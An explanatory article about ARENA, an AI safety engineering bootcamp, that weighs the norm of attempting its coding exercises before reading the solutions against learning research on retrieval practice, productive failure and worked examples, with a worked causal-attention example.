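# Attempting ARENA's exercises before reading the solutions

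## What ARENA is and what it asks of learners

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London. It teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Participants learn mostly by writing code, spending several weeks on programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a solution, which is working code by the course author that learners can open at any time. ARENA also puts the material online for free, so people study it without going to London.

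ARENA broadly expects learners to try each exercise before reading its solution, use hints sparingly, and then compare their code with the author's. This attempt-first norm is easy to break because the answer is always a click away.

### The bootcamp

ARENA advertised its second run, in 2023, as six weeks of preparation for full-time careers in AI safety research engineering. The programme now lasts four weeks, after an optional introductory week, and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch that also houses AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research. ARENA says it aims to give people the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants receive no stipend, but ARENA pays for their travel, housing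 and food.

ARENA took 29 participants through its seventh run in January and February 2026. For the eighth, from 25 May to 26 June, ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. It scheduled a ninth run for 5 October to 6 November. The weeks follow the same order each time:

- Week 0 (optional): the basics of neural networks, and PyTorch, the Python library for building them.
- Week 1: transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs. Participants build their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.
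- Week 2: reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for doing well.
- Week 3: evaluations, meaning tests of what a language model can do and how it behaves.
- Week 4: a capstone project, for which many participants replicate a research paper.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former participant and teaching assistant (TA), gives the daily timetable as a lecture at ten, lunch at noon, a break at half past three and a finish at six, which leaves roughly six hours of work. In the early weeks most of this work is pair programming, in which two people work on the same code and take turns typing. At the end of each day participants spend about two minutes on a feedback form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. Most participants in the eighth run liked pair programming, and many called it the most valuable format for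 this curriculum, but ARENA found that it divided opinion more than anything else in the programme.

When a pair gets stuck, they can call a TA through Slack, the programme's chat service. Several participants named this as one of the best things about ARENA. A participant in London can therefore ask a partner and then a TA before resorting to the provided solution. Someone studying alone has neither, so the norm of attempting exercises first is much harder for them to follow.

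### Studying the material alone

The exercises have had a new website since early 2026, with a planner for dividing the material into days and weeks. ARENA tells independent learners to go at their own pace and says it does not require a particular way of studying. It also runs a Slack group where they can find study partners.

Participants in ARENA's eighth run guessed, on average, that the material from the four taught weeks would take about 9.6 weeks to learn without the bootcamp, including 3.3 for reinforcement learning and only 1.3 for evaluations. They had just done the work with help, and their guesses don't show how many solo learners finish, though some do. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, though studying alone could be isolating. Local groups offer an option between the bootcamp and solo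 study. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* lets up to twelve people at a time work through parts of the material with an instructor in the room, on fourteen Saturdays between November 2026 and March 2027.

### The parts of an exercise

The exercises come in notebooks, documents that mix text with code the learner can run. One notebook covers a topic in about a day or two of work and divides it into many small exercises. A typical exercise has these parts:

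- An explanation of the idea, and of where it fits in the wider topic.
- A function to complete. The learner sees what the function should take in and give back, and writes the code that does it.
- Tests, which run the learner's function and check its behaviour.
- Hints, which point towards the solution but leave the learner work to do.
- The provided solution, with comments.
- Two ratings, one for difficulty and one for importance.

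ARENA rates exercises separately for difficulty and importance because fiddly exercises can teach much less than easy ones. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025), Leon Lang, who had attended the bootcamp, advises learners to go by importance and mostly ignore difficulty.

The tests matter most for the attempt-first norm because they let learners check whether an attempt works without opening the solution. Learners can then leave the solution until they have something to compare it with. This works well for exercises with one right answer, which most of them have. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* criticizes the exercises for being small and self-contained, with black-and-white answers and tests already written, whereas in real research people have to decide for themselves what to try.

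Attempting exercises before reading the solutions works less well in some of the later material. Lang found the exercises on building language-model agents "fuzzy" because there are so many ways to build an agent, and thought it reasonable to look at more of the solutions there. Participants in the eighth run similarly complained that the evaluations week gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Learners can still try such exercises first, but they will find it harder to judge their attempts, and the provided solution is only one of several reasonable designs.

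In most exercises the learner writes code, but a few call for an explanation instead. One presents a failed experiment in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. The learner has to work out why the experiment failed, and reading the answer first would leave almost nothing to do.

### How the exercises get written

Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote or assembled much of the material, though a good part of it is older. Most of the first chapter is based on exercises from MLAB, a similar earlier bootcamp. McDougall's own method has three steps.

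The first step is to find something concrete to start from, preferably code that already runs, such as a notebook that researchers released with a paper. The second is to replicate and understand the main results. McDougall works through the code in a notebook, resolving whatever is unclear and writing explanations between the pieces of code, at this stage only for personal use. McDougall puts the code into short, heavily annotated functions, partly because students will later need to understand it when they look at the answers. Annotating also forces McDougall to consider what each chunk of code is for, which shows where one exercise could end and the next begin.

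In the third step, McDougall turns the notebook into a set of exercises, trying to think like a student by turning questions about the exercises into questions about the replication. For example, to decide how to split up the material, McDougall asks which ideas each bit of code required, then looks for exercises that test one idea at a time. Places where McDougall got stuck tend to become hints. Each section opens with a few learning objectives and ideally ends with a satisfying result, such as a plot or output from a language model, so that passing a test is not the only reward.

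One example of this splitting is a set of exercises that replicates a paper on how GPT-2 predicts which of two people a sentence should name next. The exercises use path patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different input and traces the effect along a chosen route through the model. McDougall wrote many versions of this while replicating the paper, some of them complicated. The simplest, which follows a single component's effect on the model's final internal state, became the first exercise and the introduction to path patching.

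Another set of exercises covers superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in its internal activity than that activity has dimensions. Early drafts were little more than a notebook by the AI company Anthropic with some lines deleted for students to fill in. In that notebook, a calculation of dimensionality (roughly, how much room each concept gets) was inside a plotting function. McDougall thought dimensionality was worth learning and so moved the calculation into its own exercise.

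In the third case, students extract a vector (a list of numbers) from one run of a model and insert it into another run. They first write the two operations separately, then adapt their code in a later exercise to do both in a single run. McDougall had drawn a diagram to understand the difference, and a polished version of it went into the course.

All of this suits a learner who tries first. When an exercise tests one idea rather than five, a learner who fails it can tell which idea they are missing and has less reason to read the whole solution. A hint based on where the author got stuck has a fair chance of being the one a student needs. Learners whose code already works can still compare it with a well-commented solution to see why the author did it differently.

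ARENA's design makes it practical to attempt the exercises before reading the solutions, but it doesn't suit that approach perfectly. McDougall did most of the work on each of these replications in one intense weekend, and someone who can do that will easily get past things that stop a beginner for an hour, so there will be no hints at those points. Well-commented solutions are also useful to read without trying the exercises, so the design doesn't make attempting them first necessary.

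McDougall does not claim that research supports the method. The reasons given come from experience of replicating papers and writing exercises, not from a study of learning. ARENA's organisers measure their results by asking participants to rate their own skills before and after the programme. Their 2026 reports on the seventh and eighth runs mention one idea from psychology, the Dunning-Kruger effect (the tendency of people with little skill to overrate it), but only as a reason to be careful with those ratings. The effect is unrelated to whether people learn more by attempting an exercise before they see the answer.

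### Where the norm comes from

There is limited evidence that ARENA tells learners to attempt every exercise before reading the solution.

The organisers' closest statement on attempting exercises before reading the solutions is about GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types. In *New ARENA material*, an announcement from February 2026, McDougall recalls that ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without Copilot. This was because some details, such as the exact matrix multiplications inside a transformer's attention mechanism, matter for what McDougall calls a "gears-level understanding", a grasp of how the parts affect each other. The same argument applies equally to copying from a provided solution. But McDougall was discussing Copilot, and in the same announcement leans towards using AI more and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

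Lang, a participant, advises people studying alone to stay away from the solutions to the most important exercises unless they are actually stuck. This is one participant's opinion, and Lang doesn't attribute it to ARENA. In a comment under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, the former TA who wrote the essay explains that even the shorter notebooks often fit into a day only if participants skip some exercises or "cheat" and look at the solution, and adds that ARENA itself recommends this. The word "cheat" implies that participants are normally expected to try without the solution. The comment is therefore decent evidence that the norm exists, and equally good evidence that the people running the course don't want participants to follow it in every case.

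The best evidence that learners are meant to attempt ARENA's exercises before reading the solutions is the form of the exercises. An empty function with tests and hints makes little sense except as something to attempt. It seems fair to call attempting first a norm of ARENA, though not a rule that its organisers have laid down.

### A norm and a gate

Some other courses control when learners can see the solution. Real Python, a website that teaches the Python language, has coding exercises with much the same parts as ARENA's: instructions, hints, tests and a reference solution. Real Python's *Using hints and solutions in coding exercises* explains that the solution stays locked until the learner has run the tests once, to encourage people to try the exercise first. This lock is a gate, whereas ARENA has only a norm of trying first.

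The gate is easy to pass because the tests can run on unfinished code. A learner who wants the answer can press the button, watch everything fail and open the solution a few seconds later, without attempting the exercise. Still, the gate reliably adds a step before looking, which is probably enough to stop people who would have looked out of habit.

Real Python has another rule that may help more. An exercise counts as done only when the code in the learner's editor passes all the required tests, so reading the solution doesn't complete it. A learner who has looked at the solution should close it, rebuild it from memory and run the tests again. This is close to retrieval practice, which means recalling material instead of rereading it.

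Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) points out that the full set of solutions is public along with the exercises, so ARENA could hardly lock them now. Tracking which exercises learners have finished would be easier. In its report on the seventh run, ARENA said it hoped to add user accounts and progress trackers to the new website over time.

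## How participants and teaching assistants apply the norm

Leon Lang gives the most detailed advice on when to look at a solution, and it depends on the exercise. For important exercises, such as implementing attention in a transformer, Lang would keep the solution closed until actually stuck. Other tasks are useful to know but involve no interesting idea, such as logging with Weights & Biases, a tool that records the results of training runs. For these, Lang thinks learners can just read the solution and remember how to do it. They can also read the solutions to exercises with a low importance rating, or skip those exercises.

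A learner who gets stuck on an important exercise should take as little from the solution as possible, however hard the exercise is. Lang never worked through the material alone and already knew much of the theory, so this advice is a well-informed guess about what solo learners need.

### The steps in order

Combined with the tests, hints and TAs that ARENA provides, Lang's advice gives roughly this procedure:

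1. **Attempt the exercise.** Write code that might work, even if it probably won't.
2. **Run the tests.** If they fail, look at what the code produced and how it differs from what the test expected.
3. **Name what is missing.** Say in a sentence what you would need to know to continue.
4. **Take a hint, or ask a partner or TA.**
5. **Take a partial look.** If you are still stuck, open the solution, find the missing piece and read only that.
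6. **Finish alone.** Close the solution and write the rest.
7. **Compare.** Once the tests pass, read the whole solution and work out why it differs from your code.

Lang describes naming the missing piece, taking only that from the solution, and then solving the rest. The other steps follow from how the exercises work. ARENA doesn't prescribe the sequence.

Lang also doesn't say how many minutes of failure count as being stuck. A reasonable test is whether the learner has anything left to try.

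Naming the missing piece is probably the hardest step, because a learner who is lost often can't say why. The Classmethod blogger who studied the material alone found that the trouble was usually the shape of a tensor. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is its size along each one. The blogger could follow the mathematics but lost track of how the code rearranged the dimensions. Learners can check for this quickly by printing the shapes before and after the line that fails. The blogger also found that the hints didn't always explain why an implementation was correct, which is a good reason to compare one's code with the solution even after the tests pass.

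When a learner's attempt differs from the provided solution, the learner isn't always wrong. In 2025 Lang was unsure whether the material on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was fully correct, and thought some parts were poorly explained.

### An example with causal attention

This example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. The model gives each of those positions a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In causal attention, a position must not draw on later ones, because the model is learning to predict what comes next and would otherwise see the answer.

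Suppose a learner is computing the attention weights for the second of three positions, and the scores are (2, 1, 0). The third position comes later in the text, so the code has to hide it. The learner applies softmax to all three scores, gets weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and sets the last one to zero. The test fails because the remaining weights add up to 0.910 instead of 1.

The learner can now say that they need a way to hide a position without losing its share of the weight. If there is no useful hint and nobody to ask, the learner takes a partial look at the solution, reading only the order of two lines. The solution hides, or masks, the third position before it applies softmax. The learner then closes the solution.

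The obvious next attempt is to set the third score to zero before applying softmax, but this changes nothing. The score was already zero, and *e* to the power of 0 is 1, so the third position keeps its weight of 0.090. The learner still has to work out that a weight of zero needs a score of minus infinity, or in practice a very large negative number. Softmax then gives 0.731, 0.269 and 0, which add up to 1, and the test passes.

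The learner could also have fixed the first attempt without looking at the solution, by dividing 0.665 and 0.245 by 0.910. This gives 0.731 and 0.269 again, because both methods split the total weight among the visible positions in the same proportions. Masking first is safer, though, because if the hidden score is far higher than the others, the computer may round the visible weights down to zero, and the learner's code will then divide zero by zero. Someone who copied the masking line at the start would have passed the test without thinking about any of this.

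### Asking a partner or a TA

TAs can help without giving an answer. One participant in the sixth run, in autumn 2025, told ARENA that sometimes all the TAs did was "rubber ducking", and that this really helped. The term comes from programmers who explain their code aloud to a rubber duck and find the mistake while talking. This is the step in the procedure above where participants name what is missing, but done aloud to a TA.

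TAs don't need to have done an exercise to help with it. The former TA who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* had worked through only two of the five large interpretability notebooks as a participant. When helping with the others, the TA skimmed the start of each one and found this was enough to explain the key ideas and help participants continue.

Having other people around also seems to make participants try harder. A participant in the seventh run told ARENA that they "definitely worked harder at exercises" because they were there in person. In 2024 another said coworking was invaluable for motivation and "not getting stuck". After the eighth run, ARENA was considering bookable one-to-one sessions with TAs and afternoon drop-in sessions for the hardest days.

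Pair programming makes it less clear who has attempted an exercise. OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* describes ARBOx as a two-week bootcamp in Oxford that teaches a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus. One participant, an app developer with little machine-learning experience, was often the weaker partner. For the weaker partner, working with someone who knows the answer is much like having the solution open. The developer still thought that a patient partner's demonstrations taught far more than struggling alone. Unlike a solution, a partner can answer questions, and the weaker partner still has to type half the time.

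### Running out of time

The attempt-first norm takes time, and the bootcamp has little to spare. ARENA told applicants for its seventh run that they would spend most early days on structured exercises covering all the essential material in a chapter. But Lang counted nine days of material for the week on transformers and interpretability, and said participants attempt only some of it. The former TA recalls that this week had five or six large notebooks for its last three days. One recommendation was to try two on Wednesday and Thursday, then continue with the preferred one on Friday. In the eighth run, some participants reported that they and others got only about halfway through the week's intended material.

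Looking at solutions is one way to keep up. The former TA reports that ARENA recommends skipping exercises or peeking at solutions, and agrees with this given the time available. The TA also claims to have got a good part of the value of the unfinished notebooks without doing any of their exercises. This is only one person's impression, although the TA did manage to help other people with those notebooks. That experience is better evidence that the TA could explain the ideas than that they could write the code.

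The app developer from ARBOx, by contrast, decided after Oxford not to keep up with ARENA's timetable and went through the fundamentals slowly. In an account that Claude edited from rougher notes, the developer says that racing to finish a notebook in a day gave exposure to a topic but less understanding. Gaps in PyTorch and linear algebra had been the biggest obstacles in Oxford, and flashcards, videos and extra reading did more to fill them. This complaint about speed applies to learners who follow the norm as well as to those who don't, because a learner can write a function, pass the tests and move on without understanding why it works.

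Six of the 26 participants in the eighth run thought the programme was too short, and the reasons ARENA reports were mostly about wanting time to review the material, organise it and catch up. If participants lack time for this, the first step they skip is probably comparing their answers with the solutions, because their code has already passed the tests and they have another exercise to start.

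Around ten participants also criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed. Some suggested longer lectures, even if that left less time for pair programming, or a short concept map the evening before. They wanted more explanation before they attempted anything, which is also the main issue in research on worked examples.

Lang expects people studying alone to get stuck more often and for longer, and doubts that many could manage the six or seven hours of concentrated work a day that participants do in London. In London everyone has to move through the material together, because otherwise ARENA couldn't easily re-pair people or prepare TAs for their questions. Solo learners have no timetable, so they can drop whole topics, and Lang thinks they probably should. Dropping topics seems better than covering everything with the solutions open.

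Lang suggests doing all of the day on convolutional networks (an older design, mostly for images) except the bonus material, and almost all of the day on building a transformer. Lang says learners can skip the day on ray tracing and the section on distributed training, and regards the rest of the interpretability week as optional. Lang also suggests using the convolutional network and transformer days as a trial. Someone who can finish them alone can probably manage the rest, and the time they take indicates how long the rest would take.

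Lang does give one example of worthwhile struggle. Struggling through the first section of a set of exercises on generating test questions with a language model taught Lang a lot about writing prompts.

### What the surveys can show

ARENA's surveys ask participants how confident they are that they could build a DQN agent. DQN (deep Q-network) is a reinforcement learning method in which a neural network estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to. The averages below are out of 10.

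| Run | Participants | Confidence before | Confidence after | Enjoyment of exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth (autumn 2025) | 27 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Seventh (early 2026) | 29 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Eighth (summer 2026) | 26 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

Participants' confidence rose a lot in every run, and at least some of the increase is probably real. They also became more confident about simpler tasks. In the eighth run, their average confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks at the end.

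These figures can't show whether attempting first helps, because participants rated themselves and ARENA had no control group. The 2026 reports also don't mention how people used the solutions. Someone who wrote every line and someone who read half the answers count equally in the average, and both could have become more confident.

The starting scores are also unreliable. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that the comparison might understate their progress, because they hadn't known at the start how much they didn't know. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged their skills. In the eighth, most thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought theirs had been too low.

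In the comments under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, JamesH, one of ARENA's organisers, mentions an unpublished analysis suggesting that attending makes a difference for applicants on the margin of acceptance. He concedes that this might be because ARENA looks good on an application. Even if that explanation were ruled out, the result would reflect the whole programme, including its TAs, talks and free lunches, rather than the attempt-first norm alone.

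In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure learning by something other than self-report. They proposed scoring participants' work on open-ended exercises and judging capstone projects on criteria including depth of understanding and good coding practice. The 2026 reports still rely mainly on surveys.

### Whether the exercises prepare people for research

Even if attempting exercises first is the best way to learn from them, they might be the wrong thing to practise. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that AI safety isn't short of the knowledge in the notebooks. Researchers need to choose experiments, set up infrastructure and develop a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, and participants get little practice at this. For example, they mostly use the hyperparameters (settings that control how a model trains) given in the notebook, and have no time to learn to tune them.

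The essay proposes replacing the taught weeks with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on tools and working methods. Applicants would have to know the notebooks already and pass a test on them.

This is a good argument for doing fewer exercises and starting a project sooner, but a much weaker one for reading more solutions. According to the essay, the exercises remove uncertainty and decision-making, and learners face whatever uncertainty is left while attempting them.

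A past participant who had since completed MATS, a research training programme, supported the essay in the comments. They said that solving specific problems had not made them much better at research, and that most of the really valuable material would fit into a week. They most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, and the people they met.

Participants surveyed on the last day were more positive about the teaching. When ARENA asked those in the eighth run for their most valuable gain, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned connections and 5 mentioned confidence. In the seventh run the three counts were nearly equal, at 14, 12 and 12. The past participant's view still deserves some weight because it comes from someone who has tried to use the skills in research. But it is one view, and people who do well in research may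 forget how much they had to learn.

Most of the others who replied liked the idea of research sprints, but not as a replacement. One commenter expected participants to be rusty and to spend part of each week reviewing ARENA's material, and thought they would need TAs and very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours. An organiser of ARBOx wanted the sprints as a next step after programmes like ARENA. When asked whether ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills, participants rated their agreement at 9.15 out of 10 on average, though the organiser warned that such self-reports can be misleading.

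JamesH and the essay's author agreed that the main question was whether four weeks of sprints would do more good than four weeks of exercises. JamesH expected sprints to do more good for people who already knew the material. But people generally struggle to learn it alone, so a programme that required that knowledge would have trouble finding applicants. The author had argued earlier that most participants could run a solid research sprint without doing ARENA first. They therefore disagree partly about who attends. Participants who can't yet build a transformer have more to gain from attempting every exercise than those who can already do research, who may well be wasting their time.

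## What learning research says about attempting first

Researchers disagree about whether beginners should try a problem before they see how to solve it. Some have found that an early attempt, even a failed one, helps learners make sense of the explanation that follows. Others have found that beginners learn more by studying solutions. If the second group is right, participants who can't yet build a transformer may need to look at the solutions sooner than others.

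It is easy to merge three different findings here:

- Students learn more in classes where they do something than in lectures.
- People remember material for longer if they recall it than if they reread it.
- Trying an unfamiliar problem before a teacher explains it can make the explanation more useful.

A first attempt at an ARENA exercise is most like trying an unfamiliar problem, while writing the same function again a week later, without looking at the old code, is more like recalling studied material.

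### Active learning

*Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared traditional lecturing with active learning in undergraduate courses. In active learning, students spend at least some class time on activities or discussion. The courses ranged from those that spent only 10 to 15% of class time this way to those with no lectures.

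Students in courses that used active learning scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests than students in lecture courses, enough to move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile. Failure rates averaged 21.8% with active learning and 33.8% with lectures. The few experiments that assigned students at random found much the same result for test scores, though the instructors who used active learning had all volunteered to do so.

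Freeman and colleagues' results are strong evidence for having people write code all day instead of listening to lectures, but very weak evidence about when to open the solution. They studied only class sessions, not laboratories or homework, and a participant who reads one solution before writing the next function is still learning actively. They also lacked the data to tell whether more activity is better, so their results aren't evidence against the longer morning lectures that some participants wanted.

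### Recalling what you have studied

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they could remember of the other, without feedback.

Five minutes later, the students remembered 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had recalled. After two days, they remembered more of the recalled passage, by 68% to 54%. After a week, they still remembered more of it, by 56% to 42%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

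In a second experiment, 180 other students each worked on one passage for four periods. These are the shares they remembered:

| Four periods | After 5 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage read it about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it between three and four times. The students who only read were the most confident that they would remember it a week later.

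A learner who reads a solution, types it out and passes the tests a minute later is much like a student taking the five-minute test. The code works and the learner feels they know it, but neither is much evidence of what they will remember next week.

Retrieval practice starts once the learner has understood the code and has to produce it again. A first attempt doesn't count, because nobody can recall a solution they have never seen. Finishing an exercise alone after reading part of the solution involves a little retrieval, and redoing the whole exercise days later involves much more.

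It is also unclear how well results about sea otters carry over to technical work. Murray, Horner and Göbel note in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* that earlier reviews covering many subjects put the benefit of retrieval at 0.5 standard deviations or more. One of these was Yang, Luo and colleagues' *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, which covered classroom studies. For mathematics, Murray and colleagues found only seven studies that compared retrieval with restudying. The average benefit was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.44, so there may be no benefit.

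Two of those seven studies come fairly close to what ARENA learners do. In a 2018 study of multiplying fractions, Fazio compared students who practised the procedure from memory with students who had a worked example to follow. Students with the worked example did better on an immediate test, but practising from memory led to better retention on a later one. Dirkx and colleagues had secondary-school pupils either read a text on calculating probabilities or alternate between reading it and taking tests. The pupils who took tests were better at remembering the facts and applying the procedure.

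*Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. This review of primary and secondary schools found that practice tests generally raised achievement. But in exploratory analyses, the tests seemed to help less when the material was complex, meaning that learners have to hold several connected things in mind at once, or when the alternative was itself an active way of learning. Both conditions apply to ARENA. Causal attention, for example, is complex because the mask makes sense only together with softmax.

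The evidence for waiting before redoing an exercise is better. Murray and colleagues found that spreading mathematics practice over several sessions beat doing it all in one session by 0.28 standard deviations, a result that was robust across 27 studies. Someone who plans to implement attention twice should probably wait a few days in between.

### Guessing before you know the answer

In pretesting experiments, people guess the answer to a question and then learn the correct one. In one experiment from *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials*, participants guessed only about 4 to 8% of the answers correctly. The researchers excluded the questions participants had guessed correctly so they could measure the effect of wrong guesses. On the final test, participants who had guessed answered 63.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 49.4%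 for participants who had only studied.

This is encouraging for anyone whose first attempt fails, but the benefit may be narrow. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) reviewed experiments on prequestions, which people try to answer before reading a text or hearing a lecture that contains the answers. Answering prequestions improved later performance on the same questions by 0.54 standard deviations, but on other material from the same text or lecture by only 0.04.

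The usual explanation is that a question directs people's attention to its answer. Someone who has just failed to write the masking step will probably read that part of the solution closely, but shouldn't expect the attempt to help with the rest of the notebook.

The guess may not have to come first. In *Testing before learning*, Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025) tested some people before they saw the material and others afterwards, while a comparison group copied the correct answers. Both tested groups remembered more than the people who copied, and the researchers found no difference between testing before and testing after. In *Prequestions do not enhance the benefits of retrieval in a STEM classroom*, Geller, Carpenter and colleagues found that asking chemical engineering undergraduates a question before the lesson added nothing to the benefit of retrieval.

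These results are evidence against a strict rule of always attempting an exercise before reading the solution. Reading the solution, closing it and rebuilding the code from memory might work about as well. Copying the solution looks like the worst choice. But these experiments mostly measured memory for answers, and a learner also needs to understand why the code is written the way it is.

### Productive failure

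The main evidence that an early attempt improves understanding comes from research on productive failure, a teaching design in which students work on a problem they can't yet solve and then learn the standard method. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes Kapur's experiment, published in 2012, with 133 students aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore. The topic was standard deviation, which none of them had studied.

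One set of students began with a table of the goals three football strikers had scored in each of 20 years. They had 40 minutes to invent a formula showing which striker was most consistent. They worked in groups that each produced about six solutions, but no group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked consistently. The teacher then compared their solutions with one another and taught the standard solution.

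The other group started with the teacher's explanation and a series of worked examples, each followed by a similar problem, and then attempted the problem about the strikers. Both groups had the same teacher, four 50-minute periods, and the same practice problems at the end, so the main difference was the order.

On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first did better at explaining why the formula has the form it does and at adapting it to a topic they hadn't been taught. They were no better at calculating a standard deviation. Kapur and Roll call the advantage significant but don't say how large it was. Kapur compared existing classes instead of assigning individual students at random, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

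The result has held up across many studies. Sinha and Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies, with more than 12,000 participants. Trying problems first improved understanding and the ability to apply it to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The effect reached 0.58 in studies that closely followed the principles of productive failure. Kapur co-wrote both the principles and the review, so an independent check of the larger figure would be useful.

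A university course gives weaker support. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an ETH Zurich press release, students could choose to attempt problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. Historically, about 55% of students had passed the course. The success rate was 20 percent higher among students who attempted the problems, but students who volunteer for extra work might well have passed more often anyway.

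### How an ARENA exercise compares

Unlike in the strikers problem, ARENA explains the idea before learners write the function, so they don't have to invent attention from nothing. In this respect they are closer to the students Kapur taught first. ARENA's learners still haven't seen the code, so research on productive failure applies only to the part of the exercise that the explanation leaves open.

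Kapur and Roll also recommend problems that allow many approaches and involve little calculation. In Kapur's experiment, students who produced more solutions learned more, though this may partly be because stronger students think of more solutions. Most ARENA exercises have one right answer, and learners can spend most of an attempt rearranging tensors. The exercises on building agents fit the recommendation better. Contrary to Lang's advice, productive failure research therefore suggests that learners may benefit most from attempting them before reading the solutions.

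The teaching afterwards matters as much as the attempt. A teacher showed Kapur's students how their ideas fell short of the standard solution, but ARENA's learners have to work this out by comparing their code with the provided solution. If they don't make the comparison, to save time, they skip the step that is supposed to make the failure productive.

Kapur and Roll also suggest using the method only for three to five big ideas in a semester. In Tech & Learning's *Study*, an article about the 2021 review, Sinha says that teaching first works just as well for learning to carry out a procedure. This supports Lang's advice to attempt the attention exercises but just read how to log a training run.

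### The case for worked examples

The case against attempting first rests on cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in working memory at once. Beginners who don't know a method have to search for one, repeatedly looking for a step that brings them closer to the goal. Likourezos and Kalyuga explain that this search places a heavy load on inexperienced problem solvers. It can leave them little capacity for noticing what the solution has in common with others, which is what they would need to remember next time.

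A learner whose code fails because two tensors have incompatible shapes might swap a pair of dimensions, get a different error, swap another pair and eventually pass the test. This attempt may have taught them only that the last swap worked. They could have spent the same time reading the solution, with the shapes written beside each line, and working out why the dimensions go in that order.

Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that algebra students needed considerably less time to study worked examples than to solve ordinary problems, and that they then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. These gains appeared only when the new problems had the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that learning general rules may take considerable practice with a wider range of problems. Reading one attention function may therefore help someone write a very similar one,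 but help little with an unfamiliar variant.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in 2006 that discovery, inquiry and problem-based teaching all produce poorer learning than direct instruction, because the lack of guidance burdens working memory with things that don't help people learn. This is a good objection to leaving beginners alone with a problem indefinitely, but a weaker one to productive failure, since Kapur and Roll also think students need direct instruction and disagree mainly about when it should come. An ARENA learner can get guidance at any time by opening the solution, so the objection applies mostly to people who run out of ideas and still refuse to look.

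Reading ARENA's solutions also differs somewhat from the method these researchers recommend. Teachers often pair a worked example with a similar problem for the student to solve, as the teachers in Kapur's research did. ARENA mostly gives one exercise per idea, so someone who reads the solution has no similar problem left to solve. Closing the solution and rebuilding the function would partly make up for this.

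### When examples stop helping

Worked examples help people less as they learn more, and can eventually hold them back, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that support which reduces beginners' mental load may do nothing for people with more knowledge, or even make them learn less. Someone who already has a method gains little from following another person's steps, and has to spend effort reconciling the two.

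*Self-explanation in the domain of statistics* reports an experiment with four groups of students. One group read about statistics, another also answered open-ended questions, a third answered questions and formulated their own arguments, and a fourth studied worked examples of such arguments. Students with little prior knowledge gained the most understanding from the worked examples, while those with more gained the most from formulating arguments themselves.

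Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod recently combined 60 studies of expertise reversal, covering 176 measured effects and almost 6,000 learners. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a blog post about the review, learners with little knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those who already knew a good deal did better with less.

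Attempting first probably helps most when learners know enough to try something sensible but can't yet see the whole solution. Complete beginners may learn little from a long unaided attempt, and people who can already write the function have little left to learn from writing it. This makes it harder to recommend one rule for a whole cohort.

### Adults who can already program

These experiments used prose passages, algebra, fractions and statistics, mostly with school pupils and undergraduates. ARENA's participants are adults who already code well, so they don't have to think about Python's syntax while learning a new idea. This should leave them more working memory for an attempt than a complete novice would have.

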